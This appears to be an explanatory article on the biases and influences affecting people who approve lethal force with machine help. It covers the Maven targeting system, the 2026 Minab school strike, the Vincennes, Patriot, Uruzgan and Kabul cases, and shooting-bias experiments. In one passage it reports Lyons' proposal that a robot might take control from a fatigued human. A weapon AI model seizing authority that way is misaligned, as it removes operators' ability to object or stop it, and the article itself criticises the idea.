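# Making psychological and social influences visible to people who decide on lethal force with machines

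## What does it mean to make the influences on a lethal decision visible?

In armed forces, a decision to kill usually involves several people and machines. Cameras and radars collect evidence, software sorts it, analysts interpret it, a commander approves an attack, and a crew or a guided weapon carries it out. Together with their procedures, these people and machines form a human-machine system. The people in it are open to influences that have little to do with the target. They tend to see what they expect, they follow a machine's advice too readily or dismiss it, they get tired, and they go along with their colleagues. The screen may also act as what the engineer Mary Cummings called a moral buffer, letting people distance themselves from the harm they cause.

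Making an influence visible means giving operators a fair chance to notice it while they can still change the decision. An operator here is anyone in the chain who approves, directs or can stop a use of force, which can include analysts and commanders as well as the person at the controls. If an inquiry finds months later that a tired analyst misread a photograph, it explains the influence too late to change the decision. The subject is mostly studied in human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. It also comes up throughout the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Researchers have hardly ever run tests with people who operate such weapons, so much of the evidence comes from other groups, such as cadets, and from other fields, such as medicine.

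### One strike, from sensor to weapon

A drone is circling a walled compound where a truck has just stopped. The strike that follows is invented, but most of its steps come from published accounts of American practice.

People make the first judgement before any pictures arrive, when they choose to send the drone to this compound and not to another. Software then scans the video and marks objects it classes as vehicles, weapons or people. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 for this kind of job. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that analysts at the time were searching drone footage frame by frame. People chose the images the software learned from and the confidence level at which a mark appears, although nobody judges this truck at the moment the software marks it. A human analyst then has to decide whether the long object on the truck is a rocket launcher or a drainpipe.

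The analyst also looks up the compound in a database, and so depends on whoever last updated the entry, which may be out of date. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database.

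After the analyst names the object, a decision-support system uses software to sort information or recommend an action, which a person may accept or reject. Newsmax describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighs the available forces and gives a commander a set of options. The commander then judges whether the compound is a lawful target, what harm the attack would do to civilians, and whether it would be better to wait. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the safeguards US forces had built up for this stage: several sources of intelligence, teams that advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that the target is a lawful military objective.

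The drone crew receives the order along with some of the intelligence behind it, and a machine may have edited that intelligence too. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a secret classification within seconds, so that they could share it more easily with drone operators. Lowering a document's classification normally means removing information, and the crew cannot see what was removed. The crew still has the last look at the target before firing, when they can check whether it is the same truck and whether a child has walked into view. After they release the missile, its guidance takes over and they have very little time to change their minds.

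Conclusions travel down such a chain more easily than doubts do. The analyst may have thought "probably a launcher" where the commander reads "launcher".

### Influences that should count and influences that should not

A contextual influence is anything other than evidence about the target that changes the decision. Some of these influences should change it. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, can forbid a strike however clear the evidence is. Reliable earlier intelligence about a district should also affect how an analyst interprets a blurred image from it. Fatigue and a superior's impatience should not change the decision, because they carry no information about the truck. The table shows where people and machines make judgments in the invented strike, with an example of both kinds of influence at each step.

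| Step | Who or what judges | Should count | Should not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | A person | A tip from a source with a good record | Habit: the crew always watches this road |
| Marking objects in the video | Software, at a threshold that people set | The software's known weakness in fog | Pressure to produce a longer target list |
| Reading the image | An analyst | Reliable intelligence about the district | The twelfth hour of a shift |
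| Ranking the options | Software | Rules of engagement, if someone has entered them | A default order that puts the quickest strike on top |
| Approving the attack | A commander | The law, and a real deadline | A superior's impatience |
| Releasing the weapon | A crew | An order to hold fire if civilians appear | Reluctance to be the one who stops it |

Designers should sometimes remove the influences in the last column rather than display them. A shorter shift, for example, probably does more good than a fatigue warning. But removal doesn't always work, because the same item can belong in either column, as a short calculation involving earlier intelligence shows.

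Suppose that one truck in ten in this district carries a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the blurred picture is four times as likely if the load is a launcher as if it is a drainpipe. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent. Now a dependable source, independent of the picture, reports launchers at this compound. The report multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. An analyst would be wrong to ignore the report. But if the analyst passes on that 80 per cent, and the commander has read the same report and counts it again, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97 per cent, without any new evidence.

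The commander needed to know that the analyst's estimate already included the report. This is a matter of provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of information, when, and how anyone altered it. Keeping the report from the analyst would not have been a good solution.

Haste is just as hard to classify. A deadline is real if a truck will reach a crowded town in ten minutes, but not if a headquarters wants its list finished by noon. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency" at the start of the war. The commanders may well have thought their deadline was real. If the account is right, the strikes went ahead despite a visible warning, so people who design displays can't assume that showing a warning is enough.

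Taking people out of a step removes their fatigue from it, but the result still depends on whoever set the threshold or maintained the database. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error.

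### Three things a system can show

A system can show operators the situation outside, the machine's reasoning, or the condition of the people who are deciding. At the compound, the first would show the truck, the wall and a school two streets away. The second might show that the software classed the load as a launcher from its shape alone, with 70 per cent confidence. The third would show that the analyst is eleven hours into a shift and read the source's report before looking at the picture.

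Lyons (2013) gave a clear early statement in robotics of the idea that a machine might report on people as well as on itself. *Being Transparent about Transparency*, written at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, separated robot-to-human transparency from robot-of-human transparency. Robot-to-human transparency is what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings. Lyons divided it into four models, which cover the robot's purpose, its current task (with its progress, limits and errors), how it analyses data, and its environment. For example, if a person knows that the robot's analysis combines satellite images with data from ground sensors, and also knows that an enemy has compromised the sensors, the person can take over more of the work.

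Robot-of-human transparency is what the robot conveys about the people. One part covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the machine currently has. The other is a model of the human's state, including workload, fatigue, and emotions such as fear or anger.

Lyons proposed this scheme but did not test it, and it needs two changes before it is applied to weapons. First, the human-state model leaves out much of what sways a lethal decision. Measures of workload and fatigue don't show what an analyst expected to see, or whether a captain agreed because a colonel was in the room. Second, and more worrying, are the suggested responses. Lyons proposed that a robot that senses a human is overloaded might recommend more autonomy for itself, and that it might even take control from a fatigued human if safety required it. That is sensible for a car whose driver is dozing, but a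 weapon built that way would gain authority just when its operator was least fit to object.

Most work on transparency has focused on the outside situation and the machine's reasoning. Lyons observed in 2013 that researchers had so far limited the idea to explaining odd behaviour, giving reliability figures and describing how a system analyses data. The 2018 review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* lists observable and predictable system behaviour as one of the most common meanings of transparency. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes interfaces that present the system's status and, where people operate it remotely, its environment. These three works agree, though they are too few to represent the whole literature. The usual term, agent transparency, also means showing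 operators what a machine is doing, why, and how sure it is.

Some design methods also focus on the people making the decision. Operator-state monitoring estimates fatigue, stress, workload or attention from behaviour or body signals. Cognitive forcing makes users think or check before they can see or accept a recommendation. A reflection machine is software that presents questions about a person's reasoning without recommending a decision.

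### In the loop, on the loop and in control

Officials often answer worries about killing with machines by pointing to the human in the loop. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person acts, as when a drone crew must press the release. A person is on the loop when the machine can act alone but the person supervises it and can intervene, as when a guard has time to stop an automatic gun's next shot. If nobody does either, the human is out of the loop. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between being on the loop and out of it as a matter of degree. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop systems because people can hardly keep up with them, even where people may intervene.

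TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, giving the standard assurance about the Iran war: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That puts a person in the loop but leaves open how much they knew or how long they had. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators get "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence.

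Three biases can affect someone who is fully in the loop. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the machine failed to flag. An example of the second error comes from the Minab inquiry. Officials said that some Central Command staff had expected their software to point out dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

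Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is more reliable than the alternative. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, according to the paper, rejecting a correct identification by the ship's own combat system. A display designed to stop operators from accepting bad advice may also lead them to reject good advice.

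Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence so that it fits what one already believes. It occurs even when no machine is involved. For example, an analyst who expects to find a launcher might zoom in on the tube a truck is carrying and never check whether the truck came from a building site.

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long, and who can call it off, would probably meet this standard, but one who approves a target list without reading it would not. Puscas credits the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the concept and notes that it is still ambiguous in theory, practice and law. Groups that favour a ban have also worded the requirement differently. Article 36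 asked for "adequate contextual information", while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for "full contextual and situational awareness". Under either wording, it is unclear whether operators must also be aware of what is influencing them.

Puscas also describes three practical measures of control from a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross: limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and human-machine interaction during use. Making influences visible is mainly part of human-machine interaction, so it can help only where the other two measures leave an operator something to decide.

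### The Maven Smart System and other systems in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision-support system for targeting, grew out of Project Maven, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. It combines satellite imagery, sensor data, intelligence on the enemy and troop positions in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how staff can plan strikes in it by clicking, dragging and dropping. Users could also query it in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model, though Newsmax reported in April that this arrangement was ending in a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but was used with Maven to identify points of interest.

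Maven's role in the US-Israel war against Iran was once known only from anonymous reports, but a Pentagon official has now described it publicly. At an event in September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and another official said that it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Senior officials have also said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

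Stanley's figure works out at one target about every four minutes, day and night. Many teams work in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, again relaying Bloomberg, offers better evidence on that. It reports that people familiar with the Pentagon's review of Minab said Maven had helped cut much of the target preparation from hours of staff work to minutes. Kahn and colleagues also report that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only twenty personnel to match a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. Having fewer people in the chain reduces the number who are tired, but also the number who might notice that something is wrong.

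Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is limited and old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The current version may do better. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars reports no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

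Other armies have comparable tools. Kahn and colleagues list Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukraine uses to combine battlefield sensor data. They also think it is probably wrong that operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's output, as early reports said. All of these are decision-support systems, which leave a person formally in the loop.

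Who or what was to blame for Minab remains in dispute. Semafor's sources blame humans rather than AI, Bloomberg's describe heavy reliance on Maven, and Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because expecting software to catch stale intelligence, when nobody has established that it can, is a human error about what a machine can do. According to Zee News, Palantir has added functions to Maven since the strike that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. As described, these functions examine only the file on the target and not the people reading it.

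## What did operators fail to see in past mistaken attacks?

Investigators of earlier mistaken attacks did examine the people interpreting the information. Between 1988 and 2021, US sailors, missile crews, drone crews and commanders killed airline passengers, allied and American aircrew, and Afghan civilians after mistaking them for enemies. The evidence comes from serving personnel in real operations, which is rare in this field. None of these personnel supervised a weapon that chose its own targets, although the Patriot crew in 2003 came close, because the battery's computer classified the objects on their screen.

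### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a scheduled trip to Dubai. The Airbus left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military and airlines shared. Seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing some 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. The findings are unusually useful because Fogarty could compare what the crew said and remembered with second-by-second data taped by the Aegis combat system, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The table gives times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

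| Time | What the tapes recorded | What people did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0647–0648 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, answering with code 6760 | The identification supervisor checks an airline timetable; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | He reports a momentary military code, and "F-14" goes out on the voice circuit |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser reports an F-14 to headquarters; another officer says it may be an airliner |
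| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 0653 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | An operator starts to call out a falling altitude |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 43 seconds later | Missiles hit at 13,500 feet | Several operators later remember the plane at 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The airliner's identification as an F-14 began with a radio reply attributed to the wrong aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The airliner answered in Mode III, which any aircraft may use. Mode II is military, and intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14 fighters. The identification supervisor selected the plane on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The plane's symbol moved towards the ship, but the zone his equipment was querying stayed over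 the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

The label then spread by voice. The supervisor announced it, a second operator tagged the track "F-14" on one of the large screens, and the air-warfare adviser passed it to headquarters, which agreed to an attack if warnings failed. The main Aegis computer never held a Mode II code for this plane. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else in the combat centre questioned the label.

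The reported fall in altitude is harder to explain, because it came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console would have shown the plane climbing steadily. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures. But Fogarty also brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and drew on their idea of scenario fulfilment, which means interpreting events to fit a scenario one already expects. On this account, once the coordinator heard "F-14", he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack.

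The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian operation around the 4 July holiday, F-14s had just moved to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. A local instruction also required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, said he would have that guidance corrected.

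Deference also contributed to the mistake. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him as his adviser, and had also given him the job of talking to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated air defence. The petty officer thought this replacement was weak and began to lead in his place, and by the end he was shouting his reports. The adviser could have checked them on the console in front of him, but instead he passed them on to Rogers and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

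Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. His large screen showed a track's course and speed but not its altitude, so he depended on what people told him. He also treated the plane's silence as evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought that the Iranian pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the ship's warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for, but Rogers could see neither problem from where he sat.

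He also found it suspicious that the plane was flying three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the adviser's screen showed it as a single line.

### Cummings and Kahn on the Vincennes

Two later accounts of the shootdown have opposite implications for designers. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display. She writes that it omitted the rate at which the target's altitude was changing, so controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate in their heads or on scratch pads. This implies that the crew needed a better display. Kahn and colleagues hold that the crew rejected a correct identification, which would imply that operators should trust the machine more.

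Cummings is partly right. Fogarty's list of what an operator saw after selecting a track includes altitude but not rate of climb. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screen, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted it to look at also showing whether a contact was ascending or descending. But an operator who read the altitude twice as it rose from 7,000 feet to 9,000 and then 11,000 could tell without a scratch pad that the plane was climbing. Fogarty did not conclude, as Cummings says the investigation did, that an inadequate and overly complex display caused the accident. The plane was also climbing towards the *Vincennes*, which is one reason it frightened people, and not away from it as Cummings writes.

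The claim that the crew rejected a correct identification is weaker. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The system held the right altitude and transponder code, but a military plane can also send a Mode III code, and Crowe thought that no sensor had clearly ruled out an F-14. So the crew had no machine identification of an airliner to reject. They did neglect correct numbers in favour of spoken reports, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But the false F-14 label started with a machine reading that an operator believed. Algorithm aversion therefore describes at most half of what happened, and the operator's trust in that reading looks more like automation bias.

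The tapes also show that a track number was reused, which neither account mentions. The airliner was first numbered 4474 on the data link between ships, then 4131. Within minutes a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the *Vincennes* called up that record for five seconds. It showed a speed of 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though the tapes put it at about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the strike aircraft's recorded altitude, 11,900 feet, doesn't match what they remembered. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two tracks had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked about 4474 and got an answer about the wrong plane.

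Even a perfect altitude display might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably didn't decide the matter, because without it the plane would still have been an "assumed hostile" coming straight at a ship in the middle of a battle. If Crowe is right, the label that the crew applied to everything leaving Iran mattered more than any figure on the screen.

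### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot case, the machine itself produced the wrong label. Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), a US Army Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the conclusions of the RAF's board of inquiry.

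The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading directly for them. Their equipment queried the object and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer assigned the symbol using criteria that the crew could not see on the screen. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice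 spotting false alarms.

Other people held information that might have stopped the launch. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The Tornado's crew believed the transponder was working, so they had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without one.

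Of these cases, this is the clearest example of automation bias, but the crew believed the machine because their instructors had taught them to, and its display showed a conclusion without the grounds for it. A display showing "matches a generic missile profile, no Iraqi type confirmed" might have prompted them to check again. The board didn't test that, and the crew had only a minute to decide.

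On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Cummings treats this shootdown and the Tornado's together, and misdates both to 2004. Citing an Army air-defence command's account, she reports that displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators, who lacked training, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. In the RAF board's account of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about a minute and launched the missile themselves. In the terms used earlier, that crew was in the loop, while an operator with ten seconds to veto is on the loop. Because Cummings merges the two cases, her ten seconds is not a reliable figure for the Tornado. The Army and the Navy have run air defence differently, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses incidents from both in a case study relevant to training.

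### The Uruzgan convoy

The need to decide within seconds can't explain the attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. The operation began at 0245, when three Chinook helicopters left a remote US base, according to Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). A Predator drone crew in Nevada later followed the vehicles. Time was short at 0531, when the crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead warned that they had fuel for only five more minutes unless they were going to fire, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations). But the gunship left without attacking, and the Predator crew kept watching for about three hours before helicopters struck.

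The convoy attacked in the Uruzgan incident in Afghanistan carried 30 civilians (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). US special forces on the ground had mistaken it for a Taliban force trying to outflank them (Stars and Stripes, *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*) or, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, for fighters on their way to reinforce a village. Up to 23 people died when an Army Kiowa helicopter attacked (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*).

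Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. His finding describes confirmation bias without using the term. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts, which had failed to give the ground force commander "the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a hostile threat", as quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

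The commander who ordered the strike most needed the contrary evidence, but it was filtered out as reports passed along the chain to him. The transcript of the crew's radio traffic shows how this happened. Image analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported possible children. The crew doubted it. As the description passed to the troops on the ground, the speakers began calling the children adolescents, and they agreed that an adolescent with a weapon could be dangerous. This could happen without anyone lying, because each speaker passed on a slightly firmer version of what they had heard. The commander had no way to see the analysts' original words or their doubts.

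The drone gave its operators hours of video, which may have made matters worse. After a crew has spent a morning describing a convoy as hostile, it is harder for them to abandon that description.

### The Kabul car strike

Much the same thing happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. American drones followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation and spent the day on errands, including loading containers of water. The people watching thought he was a bomber preparing an attack. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

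The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said stressed that a viewer would have had to be looking for it. His recommendations included putting people in the strike cell whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. His full report was classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge how he separated confirmation bias from an ordinary mistake.

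The Kabul strike is a harder problem for a designer than the *Vincennes*. Several of the ship's consoles showed the correct altitude, whereas the video of Ahmadi's day was equally consistent with two explanations until near the end. Highlighting the water containers would not have helped an analyst who already thought they held explosives. The analysts were not actively considering a second hypothesis, that Ahmadi was doing his job, and had nobody tracking how much of his day it explained.

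### The Minab inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike of February 2026 should be the next case in this series, and the first to cover human judgement alongside an AI-enabled targeting system. The failures that officials have described to reporters are plausible and resemble those at Uruzgan, where contrary information also existed but did not reach the commander. But until the Pentagon publishes the report, these accounts are weaker evidence than Fogarty's tapes or the RAF board's conclusions. The separate allegation about bypassed database warnings has even less support.

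### Hindsight, missing comparisons and investigators' interests

All of these investigators knew from the start who had died, which made it easier to pick out the telling clue from the hundreds that the operators had in front of them. Hindsight affects witnesses too. The *Vincennes*' air controller supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but Fogarty worked out that it was at that height about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, the supervisor's memory would have counted as further evidence that the airliner was descending before the launch. The other published accounts give no comparable record of what each operator had on the screen.

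The diagnosis of scenario fulfilment has a similar weakness. The medical team reached Bahrain after the hearing had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Once the outcome is known, almost any mistaken attack fits the diagnosis, since the operators must have believed in some scenario. To test it, researchers would have to run an experiment that varies what people expect and see whether their readings change.

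Investigators also seldom study cases where the same expectations did no harm. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to commercial ones. A sailor who assumed that a challenged aircraft was military would usually have been right, but the same assumption about any unknown aircraft would usually have been wrong, because more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. The case file can't show which assumption the crew had learned to make.

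The one partial comparison is with the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, whose crew tracked the same airliner, saw the same code and saw it climb. One crew member took it for a pilgrim flight and said he had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another officer on board judged the plane no threat to the *Sides*, based on what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. This suggests that the evidence did not have to lead to the conclusion reached aboard the *Vincennes*. But the plane was not flying straight at the *Sides*, and the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expectation from the effect of danger.

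Finally, the investigators worked for institutions that had a stake in the findings. The commander of Central Command, whose own task force had approved the shot, appointed Fogarty, a member of his staff. Crowe had at first told the public that the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Fogarty contradicted him on all three points. Crowe then reviewed Fogarty's report and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. Fogarty also recorded that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, but Crowe's review leaves this out. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears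 Captain, Crew*. A memorandum filed with the US Department of Defense report directs Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

This affects which causes come first, though it doesn't mean the findings are false, and Fogarty published a good deal that embarrassed the Navy. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that after the Tornado shootdown, US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the British plane's failed transponder and found no negligence. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, and the first five concerned the Patriot.

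## Which influences have experiments found?

Experimenters can test the effect of a false report by giving it to one group of people, giving another group none, and comparing what they do. Fogarty could not make that comparison, because he could not rerun the shootdown without the word "F-14". Most of the relevant studies vary what people have heard beforehand, the race of the person they are looking at, or the advice they get from a machine. The participants were police officers, cadets, students and members of the public, and none was operating a real weapon system at the time.

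### A false report from the dispatcher

Police officers often form an expectation before they arrive, from what a dispatcher tells them about the suspect. University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes an experiment by the criminologist Paul Taylor with more than 300 serving officers. Each officer carried a laser gun, listened to a recorded call about a possible trespasser, and then faced a large video of a man who matched the description. The man quickly pulled a phone from his pocket.

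Taylor varied only the update that officers heard after the first call. Of the officers who heard no update, 28 per cent shot the man, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6 per cent of those who heard that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone".

Taylor assigned the updates at random, so his experiment is better evidence about expectation than any of the inquiries into mistaken attacks. He attributes the result to confirmation bias, which is harder to show. An officer who hears about a gun has a real reason to think a gun more likely, just as the analyst in the invented strike had a reason to use the source's report. To call the officers biased, we would need to know how often dispatchers are right about guns, and so how much the report should have raised the officers' expectation of one. The published percentages also cover only a man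 with a phone, so they don't show how many officers, particularly those who had heard about a phone, would have reacted too slowly if he had drawn a gun.

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) estimated from a newspaper database that officers had some dispatch information in 64 per cent of American police shootings, and had heard whether the suspect was armed in 55 per cent. The paper cites the 2014 death of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol. The dispatcher had told officers about a "Black male" on the swings pointing a gun at people, and an officer shot Rice within seconds of arriving.

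Taylor also tested a remedy that gives officers no new information. The radio station KUNM reports that he ran a similar simulation with 313 officers, in which the dispatcher again mentioned a gun. When officers held the muzzle at navel height instead of pointing it at the man, mistaken shootings fell from 64 per cent to 30 per cent. Presumably, raising the gun gave some officers time to see the phone. A short delay before firing can therefore limit the harm from a false report even when nobody has corrected it.

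### Race in shooting simulations

Psychologists have mostly studied how race influences decisions to shoot by using a video game. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma* describes the original version, which researchers there have been developing since 2000. It shows young men, half of them Black and half white, in parks and city streets. Some hold guns and others harmless objects, and the player has to shoot only the armed men. The developers say the game has produced robust evidence of racial bias. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies and found that people shot armed Black targets faster than armed white ones and were more willing to shoot Black targets in general, Mekawi told WRVO (2015).

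Later results are less uniform. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, gave 330 police officers and civilians 630 milliseconds to respond and found no bias in either group's errors or reaction times. When they gave 290 participants 850 milliseconds, they did find a bias. If haste alone caused the bias, the shorter limit should have made it worse.

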